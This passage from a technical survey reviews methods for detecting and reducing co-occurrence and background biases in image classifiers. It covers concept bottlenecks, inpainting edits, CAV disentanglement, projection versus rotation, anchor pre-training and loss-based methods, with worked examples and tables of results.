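ImageNet-9 uses more natural photographs, sorted into nine broad classes. When Arefin and colleagues tested on versions with random backgrounds, CoBalT was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ERM and 81.1% for an older method, CIM. CoBalT can evidently discover and counteract background cues without labels, but it helped only a little on the photographs closest to ordinary scenes.

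Its sampling would also need to change for multi-label images, because drawing an image more often to balance one label would alter the balance of that image's other labels.

### From slots to segmentation models

A model with four slots cannot represent ten objects separately. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot methods with segmentation models, which learn to outline the objects in a picture from many human-made or machine-made outlines. One test used MOVi-E, a set of synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, and measured how well the best matching outline covered each object. The best slot method scored 29.9, and Segment Anything (SAM), a general segmentation model, scored 69.7 without training on these scenes.

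They then cut the objects out and classified them separately. On UrbanCars this could reach 100% accuracy, but only if the method picked the right object to classify. One of their two rules for picking it uses the true label. They included that rule to test the quality of the cut-outs and do not recommend it for real use. The difficulty is therefore now in choosing among the objects rather than separating them, and a multi-label scene has no single right choice.

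### Scoring concepts in each detected object

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) keeps all the detected objects instead of choosing one. Its method, OCB, is a concept bottleneck model that works as follows:

1. An object detector proposes boxes, each with a certainty score. The researchers used either Mask R-CNN, trained to detect the object categories in COCO (the source of COCO-Stuff's photographs), or SAM.
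2. OCB discards boxes that are very small, that fill more than 85% of the picture or that have low certainty. If two boxes overlap by more than half of their combined area, it keeps the more certain one. It then keeps at most k boxes.
3. It crops the picture to each box. SpLiCE, a tool that rewrites CLIP's image vector as a short list of weighted words, gives concept scores for the whole picture and for every crop.
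4. It combines these scores and passes them to a linear classifier, the only part that needs training.

The fourth step determines what information OCB retains about individual objects. For example, suppose a picture shows two people on a snowy slope. One wears a red jacket and stands on skis, and the other wears a blue jacket and has no skis. The scores below are invented.

| Concept | Whole image | Crop 1 | Crop 2 | Maximum | Sum | Count |
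|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Skis | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Red jacket | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue jacket | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |

The maximum does not show how many people there are, since a picture of the second person alone could also score 0.7. The sum combines the number of people with the strength of the scores, so one very clear person who scored 0.9 in both the whole image and a single crop would also give 1.8. The count of nonzero scores ignores how strong each score is, so a doubtful 0.01 counts as much as 0.9. It also gives 3 for two people because the whole image adds one.

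The maximum, sum and count do not show which belongings go with which person. If the skis moved to the person in blue, the 0.4 would move from crop 1 to crop 2, but all three values would stay the same.

Concatenation places the three lists of scores end to end, so it keeps this link. However, the input grows with every crop, and the result depends on the order of the boxes. A linear classifier also cannot make full use of the extra information. Let a₁ and a₂ be its weights for "red jacket" in crops 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ its weights for "skis", and suppose each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A scene then scores a₁ + b₁ or a₂ + b₂ if one person has both the jacket and the skis, and a₁ + b₂ or a₂ + b₁ if different people have them. Each pair of scores adds up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the classifier cannot rank both scenes of the first kind above both of the second. Recognising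 a skier in a red jacket in either crop requires a nonlinear step.

### Results on COCO, PASCAL-VOC and COCOLogic

OCB was tested on real multi-label photographs, unlike CoBalT. The table shows mean average precision for PASCAL-VOC and COCO, and accuracy for COCOLogic, all as percentages. "COCO groups" merges the COCO categories into broader ones, such as "animal". The second baseline has about as many active concepts as OCB but takes them all from the whole image.

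| Model | PASCAL-VOC | COCO groups | COCO categories | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.4 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Whole image, more concepts | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 68.8 |

Looking at objects separately helps on every dataset, even against the baseline with more concepts. The gain over that baseline is 1 to 3 points on the three multi-label tests.

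The gain is larger on COCOLogic, which the researchers built from COCO. Its photographs fall into ten classes defined by logical rules. "Empty Seat", for example, requires a couch or chair and no person, while "Occupied Interior" requires a couch or chair and at least one person. A model that ignored people could not tell these two classes apart. Each image satisfies exactly one rule, so the task is single-label even though the scenes contain several objects.

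Mask R-CNN improves on the stronger baseline by 8.8 points, but SAM improves on it by only 2.4, so much of the advantage seems to depend on a detector trained on the same categories the rules use. Accuracy on COCOLogic is also a poor measure of performance on the harder rules, because they have so few images. Out of about 24,500 images, "Pair of Pets" has 56 and "Animal Meets Traffic" has 24, while "Occupied Interior" has 8,252.

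No way of combining the scores was best on every dataset. With seven crops, sum and count together reached 85.7% on PASCAL-VOC, against 83.3% for the maximum. On COCOLogic the same combination reached 60.2%, against 65.3% for the maximum, apparently because the classifier overfitted to the counts. Extra crops can also add errors. When the scores were summed, accuracy on COCOLogic fell from 68.8% with three crops to 65.4% with ten, since one false detection can violate a rule that requires something to be absent.

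These experiments tested only prediction. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* does not compare skis with and without a skier, and it acknowledges that OCB does not solve the problem of shortcuts in concept-based models. A model can score higher on average on COCO with the same co-occurrence bias, because almost all the skis in COCO appear with a person.

Cropping might reduce that bias, but a box around a pair of skis usually includes the skier's legs. The detector may also have a co-occurrence bias. If it learned to detect skis from pictures of skiers, it may miss a pair leaning against a wall, and OCB would then have no crop in a case where it needs one. Small crops also produce noisy concepts. Snow, fog and evening light rarely get a box, so OCB can find them only through the scores for the whole image.

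In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) tested a related method against a spurious correlation. Their model uses CLIP to choose likely concepts for the picture, a detector to locate them and SAM to outline them. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the regions' scores, so one can see how much each region contributed. On Waterbirds, the model reached 72.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier concept bottleneck model they compared it with. Some methods without readable concepts score higher. Each Waterbirds image also has only one label.

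Their first step could miss concepts in crowded scenes. It uses CLIP to select concepts from the whole picture, so if a bus dominates the picture's vector, "person" may be left off the list and the detector won't be used to find people.

### Describing the picture in words

Word tags can identify concepts that have no outline in an image. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) starts with an image tagger with a vocabulary of 4,585 words for objects, colours, actions and places. For a photograph of a duck, the tags might include "beak", "lake", "reed", "gray" and "swim". A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) then receives the tags and the correct class, and selects the tags irrelevant to that class. In this example, it would keep "beak" as relevant and mark "lake" and "reed" as potential biases.

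MAVias next turns the irrelevant tags into one sentence, "a photo of lake, reed", and a text encoder converts the sentence into a vector. During training, two branches produce scores for the classes. The main branch sees the image and the tag branch sees only this vector. MAVias adds their scores:

z = z_main + z_tag.

After training, it discards the tag branch and uses the main branch alone.

A hypothetical example with two classes shows why this helps. Suppose the tag branch has learned to associate lakes with waterbirds, and it scores "waterbird" 3 points higher than "landbird" for a picture of a waterbird on a lake. If the main branch is neutral, the combined probability of "waterbird" is 0.95. The usual loss changes the main branch in proportion to the remaining error, which is 0.05. For a waterbird in a forest, the tag branch might score "landbird" 3 points higher, so the probability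 of "waterbird" would be 0.05 and the error 0.95. The forest picture therefore influences the main branch about 20 times as much as the lake picture.

A second term in the loss keeps either branch from taking over:

½ (‖z_main‖ − λ‖z_tag‖)².

This term keeps the size of the main branch's scores near a fixed fraction λ of the tag branch's. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 89.4%.

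The figure of 93.7% is 5 points above DISC's. Sarridis and colleagues found that when both the background and the second object were misleading, accuracy on UrbanCars dropped by 6.7 points for MAVias and 40.1 points for the best rival they tested. They also used ImageNet-9, where the biases were not added deliberately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "best rival" is the best of five other methods on each row.

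| ImageNet-9 test | Ordinary classifier | Best rival | MAVias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 97.7 | 98.2 | 96.9 |
| Random background | 85.1 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| Object on black background | 93.1 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Object removed (lower is better) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 53.0 |

MAVias relies less on the background, since it predicts the class less accurately when the object is removed, but it also does slightly worse on ordinary images. It loses 1.2 points when only the object remains, so it probably also suppresses some useful object features, such as colour.

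The method depends on each image having only one label, as in all four datasets. The tag "person", for example, is irrelevant to the label "skateboard" but defines the label "person". A multi-label version would therefore need a separate list of irrelevant tags and a separate tag score for each label in an image.

Tags also omit relationships between objects. For example, the list "person, dog, bicycle" does not record who is riding. Accuracy depends on the tag vocabulary as well. With an apparently random tenth of the words, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 78.1%, although half of the words were enough to match the full list's accuracy.

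### Learning which descriptions to propose

A fixed tagger may lack words for an unusual cue such as a coloured sticker beside a mole. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train the model that writes the descriptions instead. For each unlabelled image it writes 16 descriptions, and a separate CLIP model scores how well each description c picks out its own image x from a batch:

R(c, x) = log [ exp(t_c · v_x / τ) / Σ_x′ exp(t_c · v_x′ / τ) ].

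Here t_c is the vector of the description and v_x is the vector of the image. Training then makes high-scoring descriptions more likely, and the cycle repeats ten times.

Xiang and colleagues applied the result to 29,967 skin-lesion images from ISIC, in which coloured calibration patches appear with benign lesions. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without any hint that patches mattered. They removed 6,463 training images that matched such concepts and retrained a linear classifier. Of the flagged images, 95.5% contained patches, and the filter caught 83.4% of all images with patches.

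Inserting a patch into malignant test images that the classifier had recognised correctly caused an error in 74.9% of cases before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards. Both classifiers used the same descriptions, so the improvement comes from removing the images and retraining. A patch still reversed most of the correct diagnoses, so much of the shortcut remained.

The scoring rule may be less suitable for everyday scenes. Xiang and colleagues compared each description with 1,300 images. A description that fitted all of them equally well would score log(1/1300), or about −7.2, while one that fitted only its own image could approach 0. "Person" fits a large share of the photographs in COCO, so training does little to reward mentioning it, even though people are the most common source of co-occurrence bias in that dataset. Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's descriptions inherit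 biases from its earlier training.

### When is a discovered concept spurious?

A concept is spurious for a label if it does not define the label, and it is harmful only if the model uses it. Finding "person" in pictures of skis does not show that a classifier relies on people to recognise skis, or that relying on them would be a mistake. The methods above handle these two conditions very differently.

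CoBalT rebalances every concept in its dictionary without checking whether the concept defines a class. If one entry represented webbed feet, for example, CoBalT would favour the few landbirds assigned to it by mistake. OCB's linear weights show which concepts raise the score for a label, but a person has to judge whether those concepts should do so.

MAVias uses a language model to classify tags as relevant or irrelevant to a class from their meaning alone, before training. Its tag branch then learns which irrelevant tags predict the class, so those that don't should have little effect. Sarridis and colleagues compared the tags GPT-4o labelled relevant with their own choices. On Waterbirds, 96.1% of the tags it labelled relevant matched theirs, but it found only 79.0% of the tags they considered relevant. On UrbanCars it found 71.7%. MAVias would treat the relevant tags it missed as biases.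 For the ImageNet-9 class "carnivore", the leading irrelevant tags include "fur", which many people would call a feature of the animal.

In the ISIC experiment, human labels determined which concepts to filter on. Xiang and colleagues ranked groups of concepts by how well each group identified images from a collection known to contain patches, and filtered on the top ten. The method discovered the patches as concepts without supervision, but someone already had to know that patches were the problem.

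Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the decision by examining the internal computation of a trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of this computation using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features correspond to concepts a person can recognise. The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another in a later layer, and these connections form a graph called a concept circuit.

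For each class, Chen and colleagues find the feature with the most influence on the class score and then examine the features that feed into it. They call a strongly connected concept causal if it is often active in images of the class and spurious if it is rarely active. In one transformer, the spurious concepts included "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, which match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found.

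They also tested whether switching features off reduces a known bias. On Waterbirds, they built one circuit from pictures with water and another from pictures with land, then set the features that appeared in only one circuit to their average values. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Doing the same with sparse autoencoders, which find features in one layer at a time, reached at most 56%. This required no retraining, but they had to sort the images by background first, so this test did not use the automatic rule.

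That rule has a serious weakness for co-occurrence bias. Almost every picture of skis in COCO-Stuff includes a person. If a transformer relied on that person, "person" would be strongly connected to "skis" and usually active, so the rule would classify it as causal. Chen and colleagues define spurious concepts by how often they occur in unbiased data, which they approximate by combining images from three datasets. This helps with graffiti, which is rare on freight cars in general, but it cannot help with skis if they appear with skiers in all three datasets.

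## How can one object's effect on a prediction be separated from another's?

To isolate a person's effect on the score for "skis", researchers have to change only the person. They do this either in the image, by editing the person out, or inside the network, by altering the numbers that represent the person.

### Removing an object from the image

The simplest edit is to mask the object by covering its pixels with a flat colour. The mask keeps the object's outline, so a classifier may still detect a person from the shape alone. Inpainting uses a second network to fill the masked area with plausible background.

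Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used inpainting in an early experiment on COCO. They took each object's outline from the dataset's annotations, widened it slightly, erased the pixels inside and let the inpainting network fill the gap. They then compared edited copies of the same photograph. A copy that still contains a keyboard should score at least as high for "keyboard" as the copy from which the keyboard is gone:

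S(I − c) ≥ S(I − keyboard), for every other object c.

Their classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. In one photograph, it gave "keyboard" a score of 4.67 after they removed the keyboard and 1.99 after they removed the monitors. In others, it gave "skateboard" or "frisbee" a higher score after they removed that object than after they removed the person. The classifier could break the rule often even for classes with good average precision. For "mouse", its average precision was 0.88, but it broke the rule more than 90% of the time. It did well on both measures for visually distinctive animals such as zebras and giraffes.

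The 34% is a strict count because one bad edit among several counts as a violation. The figure was 24% when Shetty and colleagues used the average score of the copies that kept the object.

Removing an object can introduce errors into the image. Shetty and colleagues only removed objects that filled less than 30% of the image, because their inpainting network worked poorly when it had to fill in most of the picture. Shadows and reflections can also remain after the edit. Objects that touch are even harder to separate. A rider's feet cover part of the skateboard, and erasing the rider along a widened outline may damage the board. A lower score for "skateboard" would then partly reflect that damage.

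To check for such artefacts in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, Shetty and colleagues flipped the mask horizontally, so that the edit had the same shape and size but fell on a different part of the picture. The output barely changed after the flipped edit but changed a great deal when the edit removed the car or sign itself. They report this check on example images and give no count. Most removals also affected only a few specific classes, which is further evidence against artefacts, since those would probably disturb many.

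Removing cars noticeably changed the segmentation of roads in 21% of the images that contained both, and of sidewalks in 22%. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50%, often to "trash can", which is an understandable mistake about an empty pot. An edit can therefore measure a dependence without showing that it is undesirable. (SPIRE, a later method, uses similar edits to change the training data.)

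### Why one object has no single effect

Suppose that someone can make perfect edits and creates four versions of a street photograph. The table gives invented probabilities for "skateboard".

| | Person present | Person absent |
|---|---|---|
| Skateboard present | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Skateboard absent | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The person adds 0.55 when there is a skateboard and 0.25 when there isn't, so no single number describes the person's effect. The difference, 0.30, is the interaction between the two objects. Averaging the two effects gives 0.40, but this hides that the person's effect is more than twice as large with a skateboard as without one.

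Some of the interaction could come from the scale, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. But the interaction remains when measured in odds, which avoid this problem. The person's presence multiplies the odds of "skateboard" by 28.5 when the board is there and by about 8.1 when it isn't.

Shetty and colleagues removed one object at a time. In a photograph with only these two objects, that gives three of the four scores. The score with neither object is missing, so the person's effect without the skateboard is unknown. Their rule is also easy to satisfy because the classifier only has to rank the two edited images correctly. This example passes, with 0.40 for the skateboard alone and 0.30 for the person alone, even though removing the person cuts the score by more than half. The 34% violation rate therefore misses many cases in which a classifier passes but depends heavily on context.

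The number of edited versions needed to cover every combination of kept and removed objects doubles with each additional object, and snow or evening light has no outline to erase. These problems are one reason to look for representations of the objects inside the network instead of editing the input.

### Why concept directions overlap

A CAV captures whatever its example pictures share, so concepts that usually appear together tend to get similar CAVs. This can happen even if the network represents the concepts separately.

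Suppose a network represents skateboards on one axis and people on another, and each object adds 1 to its own axis. One common kind of CAV points from the average activation of images without the concept to the average activation of images with it. If 95% of the skateboard pictures and 45% of the other pictures contain a person, the two averages differ by 1 on the skateboard axis and by 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on the person axis. The CAV for "skateboard" is then (1, 0.5), so a picture of a person with no skateboard gets a positive score because people were more common in the skateboard pictures used to compute the CAV.

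Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that among the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, the CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar. Attributes that rarely appear together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had CAVs that pointed in opposite directions. Because of this overlap, adding the "necktie" direction to a picture's internal representation to edit the image can also add a moustache.

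*Explaining Explainability*, a 2024 analysis of CAVs, identifies two problems besides co-occurrence. CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across a network's layers, so that explanations based on them conflict, and a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the image. The second problem seems especially relevant to scenes, where a person may stand anywhere in the frame.

### What projection removes

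The usual way to remove a concept is projection, which subtracts the part of a vector v that lies along the concept's direction. If p is a vector of length one for "person", the result is

v′ = v − (v · p)p.

Researchers also use linear methods of this kind to erase concepts from language models.

Suppose the direction for "skateboard" is (1, 0) and the direction for "person" is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with only a skateboard has the vector (1, 0), so its skateboard score, the dot product with the skateboard direction, is 1. Its dot product with the person direction is 0.6, so projecting out that direction subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). This lowers the skateboard score from 1 to 0.64, although the picture contains no person.

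If the vectors add, a picture with both objects starts at (1.6, 0.8) and also ends at (0.64, −0.48) after projection. The person therefore no longer affects the skateboard score, but projection also weakens the signal for skateboards and removes the signal for people.

Erogullari and colleagues try to reduce this damage by training all the CAVs together with a penalty for overlap. If C is a matrix with one CAV of length one in each row, they minimise

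L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The first term keeps each CAV pointing towards its concept. The second is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular, and for the two directions above it would be 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The weight α has to balance the two terms, because a very large α would produce perpendicular directions that no longer represent their concepts. A variant puts extra weight on chosen pairs, such as those that overlap most.

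Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds in which they gave each beak type a 70% chance of appearing with a particular tail. Within 300 rounds of training, the CAVs became almost or completely perpendicular in both datasets, and their ability to separate images with a concept from images without it, measured by AUROC, fell only slightly. They also report that inserting a concept or suppressing a shortcut with the new CAVs affects correlated concepts less.

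However, the directions should be made perpendicular only if their overlap came from the example pictures. Suppose the penalty moves the "person" direction in the example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Removing this new direction leaves a skateboard picture unchanged, with a score of 1. But if the network represents a person as (0.6, 0.8), a picture with only a person becomes (0.6, 0) and still gets a skateboard score of 0.6, so the shortcut remains.

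AUROC cannot distinguish these cases well when the test images contain the same correlations. A "necktie" CAV that partly detects men will do well on CelebA, where most neckties are on men. Images that break the correlation, or edits that change one object at a time, would be better tests.

### Rotating instead of projecting

Removing one concept by projection can strengthen another's influence, even when the two are perpendicular. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) traces this to cosine similarity, which CLIP and similar models use to compare vectors. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so when projection shortens a vector, the remaining concept contributes more to the score.

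Gerych and colleagues define the bias of a vector v between two groups, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, as the difference between its similarities to them:

bias(v, c₁, c₂) = cos(v, c₁) − cos(v, c₂).

Let P be the projection onto the concept being removed. For any two groups d₁ and d₂ of a concept perpendicular to it, the bias afterwards is

bias(v′, d₁, d₂) = (‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖) × bias(v, d₁, d₂).

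The fraction is greater than 1 whenever projection removes anything. If the concepts are not perpendicular, a second term can increase or reduce the bias, so the result is harder to predict.

Their alternative, WRING, rotates the vector within the subspace of the unwanted concept. It replaces the removed part Pv with one of equal length that is equally similar to every group:

v_WRING = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w.

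Here w is a unit vector in that subspace that is equally similar to each group. The table shows both methods applied to an invented vector for a dog photograph. The directions for "indoors", "outdoors" and "labrador" are perpendicular to each other.

| Version | Similarity to "indoors" | Similarity to "outdoors" | Similarity to "labrador" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
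| Rotation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Both methods remove the preference for indoor scenes, but projection raises the similarity to "labrador" by a quarter while rotation leaves it unchanged.

How much this factor matters in practice depends on the task. It multiplies all of a vector's remaining similarities equally, so on its own it cannot change which image ranks first for a search query. The ranking changes because the background no longer affects it, which gives the breed more influence.

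In tests on photographs of faces and dogs with three versions of CLIP, WRING reduced the targeted bias and changed other biases much less than projection did. The effect on accuracy was smaller. Gerych and colleagues removed gender from CLIP's representation of CelebA images, used the model to predict hair colour, and measured worst-group accuracy for gender and for three attributes they had not tried to correct. FairerCLIP, another method, needs labels and training.

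| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

WRING scores 1.7 points higher than projection on gender. The two are within a point of each other on everything else, with projection slightly ahead on skin tone. Both do slightly worse than the original model on the three untouched attributes.

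The concepts in the face and dog datasets were also almost perpendicular, with average cosines below 0.03. Objects that constantly appear together may overlap more, and if they do, rotation also changes the other concept. A multi-label version would also have to use the rotated vector for "skateboard" and keep the original for "person", or it could not report people.

### Do objects and backgrounds simply add?

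The two-by-two table would be much simpler if a network represented a scene as the sum of its parts. Adding a person would then raise a linear classifier's score, before conversion to a probability, by the same amount whether or not the scene contained a skateboard.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested whether an image's vector is close to the sum of the vectors of its object and background. They made 300,000 composites by pasting random COCO objects onto random scenes, then compared each composite's vector with that sum. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, and 0.82 for CLIP. It was 0.72 to 0.75 for networks of the same design trained on labelled photographs, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

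These scores should be compared with a baseline, because the vectors of natural images occupy a narrow cone and all resemble one another to some extent. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, for example, the sum of any two would have a cosine of 0.58 with an unrelated third. A cosine of 0.82 is still an angle of about 35 degrees, so the addition is only approximate, though it is closer for SigLIP 2 than for CLIP.

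Zaazou and Thomas use the property to make an image encoder ignore backgrounds. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), has two stages:

1. It pastes an object onto many random backgrounds and averages the resulting vectors. The object's contribution is the same every time, while the backgrounds blur into a general average that carries no information about the class. The result is the object's anchor.
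2. It trains the encoder to give the object's anchor as the output for that object on any background.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, when 95% or 100% of the training birds appear on their usual background. The middle row is for an encoder trained with ordinary classification on the same composites as BAP.

| Encoder | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
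|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training on composites | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

The results in the 100% columns are the most striking, because the training data there contain no exceptions to the correlation, and methods such as DISC need some. BAP creates its own exceptions using outlines of the birds. The middle row shows that the composites account for much of the gain, and the anchors add another 16 to 20 points.

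Waterbirds is a favourable test for BAP because its images are also birds pasted onto scenes. On the natural photographs of CounterAnimal, BAP still improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the unchanged encoders for both pairs of birds. It also raised CLIP's accuracy at distinguishing cars from trucks by 30 points, although Zaazou and Thomas had left trucks out of the pre-training. Using 50 objects worked nearly as well as using the full set. Rough outlines reduced accuracy, and replacing outlines with boxes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.6% to 82.5%.

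Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that BAP makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes and does not work when the spurious feature is part of the object. Each of their composites also pairs one object with one background, so their scores do not show whether two foreground objects add in the same way. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum over its objects, which suggests that they might.

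Even so, BAP could not be applied to multi-label scenes without changes. A photograph of a person on a skateboard would have two anchors, one that discards the person and one that discards the skateboard, but the encoder can produce only one vector. An anchor for the pair would avoid the conflict, but the number of anchors would grow with the number of object combinations.

### Using errors to find the concept to suppress

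Projection, rotation and BAP all require someone to specify what to remove. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, instead try to identify the bias from a classifier's mistakes. Their method needs images with ordinary class labels, but it does not need bias labels or change the classifier's weights.

One method takes the images that the classifier assigned to each class and cuts them into patches. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to express the patches' activations as sums of a few non-negative concept vectors. For the class "waterbird", one concept might respond to birds and another to open sea.

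Next they take each misclassified image and move its activations a step in the direction that would reduce the loss:

a′ = a − d∇L(a).

The step has size d. If the classifier missed a waterbird on land, the step will tend to add the sea, because the bird was already there. If it mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step will tend to remove the sea. A concept's bias score is the average of two net rates. The first is how often the step switches the concept on in members of the class that the classifier missed, minus how often it switches the concept off. The second is how often the step switches the concept off in examples wrongly assigned to the class, minus how often it switches the concept on. If the net rates for "sea" were 70% and 60%, its score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with scores above 0.55 as spurious.

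To correct a prediction, the method subtracts the spurious concepts from the image's activations and rescales the result to the activations' original length. The control experiment suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Version | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.1 | 45.9 | 95.3 | 43.4 |
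| Spurious concepts suppressed | 86.4 | 63.8 | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| Random concepts suppressed | 84.8 | 43.7 | 94.1 | 45.4 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. Random suppression had no such effect on average, although its results on CelebA varied by 17.9 points between runs. Methods that retrain with group information do far better. The extended version of *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* cites 86.7% to 92.9% for them on Waterbirds and 81.1% to 88.9% on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

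The concepts on Waterbirds were easy to recognise as vegetation and sea, but those on CelebA were less clear. One concept that the method marked as spurious for "blond" consisted of patches of long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think it represents the length or shape of the hair, which is related to gender. But colour and shape occupy the same patches, so suppressing this concept may also remove evidence of hair colour, which defines the class.

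On coloured digits, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the concepts. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the colour direction was entangled with the digit's shape, much as in the projection example, where removing "person" weakened "skateboard".

The method also needs enough mistakes to study, which is a problem for rare cases such as skis without a person. All three datasets in these experiments have one label per image. A multi-label version would, like MAVias, need a separate list of spurious concepts for each label, because the method pools the spurious concepts of all classes before suppressing them.

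## How are training data and losses adapted to co-occurring objects?

A developer who can retrain a classifier can reduce its reliance on context by changing the loss or the training images. In 2020, Singh and colleagues presented two methods that change the loss, both starting from the 20 most biased pairs of target and context in a dataset. The methods need labels for the objects in each image, but not their locations.

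### Penalising overlapping activation maps

A class activation map shows how much each part of an image contributes to a class score. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 coarse grids, each responding to a different visual feature. The network averages each grid to one number and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers, with separate weights for each class. Applying a class's weights to the grids before averaging gives a map with a score at every position.

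If a classifier uses people to recognise skateboards, its map for "skateboard" will be high over the rider, where its map for "person" is high too. Singh and colleagues penalise this overlap in images that contain both the target b and the context c:

L_overlap = Σ map(i, b) ⊙ map(i, c), over all images i with both b and c.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. Suppose a picture has only two positions, one for the board and one for the rider. If the skateboard map is (0.6, 0.8) and the person map is (0.1, 0.9), the overlap is 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78. Lowering the skateboard map's value at the rider's position from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the overlap to 0.24.

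The classifier could also reduce the overlap by moving a map to an irrelevant corner of the picture. A second term therefore keeps both maps close to those of an ordinary classifier trained beforehand, written here as map₀:

L_ground = Σ |map₀(i, b) − map(i, b)| + |map₀(i, c) − map(i, c)|.

The full loss adds λ₁L_overlap and λ₂L_ground to the usual multi-label loss. The two added terms partly conflict because L_ground keeps the new maps close to those of the ordinary classifier, which is biased. If the ordinary classifier's skateboard map covers the rider, a large λ₂ will keep the new map on the rider.

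The penalty suits objects that occupy separate parts of the picture. Singh and colleagues note that it may fail when objects overlap, as a person and a shirt do. It does not apply to attributes such as "striped", which have no clear region of their own. It also discourages the classifier from using the area around the rider, even when that area helps to identify the board.

### Reserving features for the rare cases

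Feature splitting, their other method, puts no limits on where the classifier looks. It divides the 2,048 features at random into two halves, x_o and x_s, and divides the weights of the last layer in the same way. The class scores are then

ŷ = W_oᵀx_o + W_sᵀx_s.

Training uses both halves of the features for most images. But when skis appear without a person, the method replaces x_s with its average over the last ten batches and blocks any update to W_s, so the classifier has to recognise the skis from x_o alone. At test time it uses all the features for every image, so no one has to specify whether the context is present.

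Since x_o has so few of these cases to learn from, they also get a higher weight in the loss:

α = √(images with target and context / images with target only).

For skis and people in COCO-Stuff, this is √(2,180 / 29), or about 8.7. (Singh and colleagues printed 2,209 co-occurring images, but later confirmed the correct count as 2,180.) Without the square root, the weight would be about 75, and the 29 exceptions would count as much as all the other ski images together. With it, they count as much as about 250 of those images. Singh and colleagues also set a minimum weight of 3 on COCO-Stuff.

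### Results and a reproduction

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt both methods from scratch because no code was available, and compared them with simpler alternatives. The table gives mean average precision (%) on COCO-Stuff for the 20 biased classes.

| Method | Original, exclusive | Original, co-occurring | Reproduction, exclusive | Reproduction, co-occurring |
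|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Separate class for target with context | 19.1 | 64.3 | 25.4 | 64.7 |
| Remove co-occurring images | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |
| Tenfold weight on exclusive cases | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Map-overlap penalty | 26.4 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
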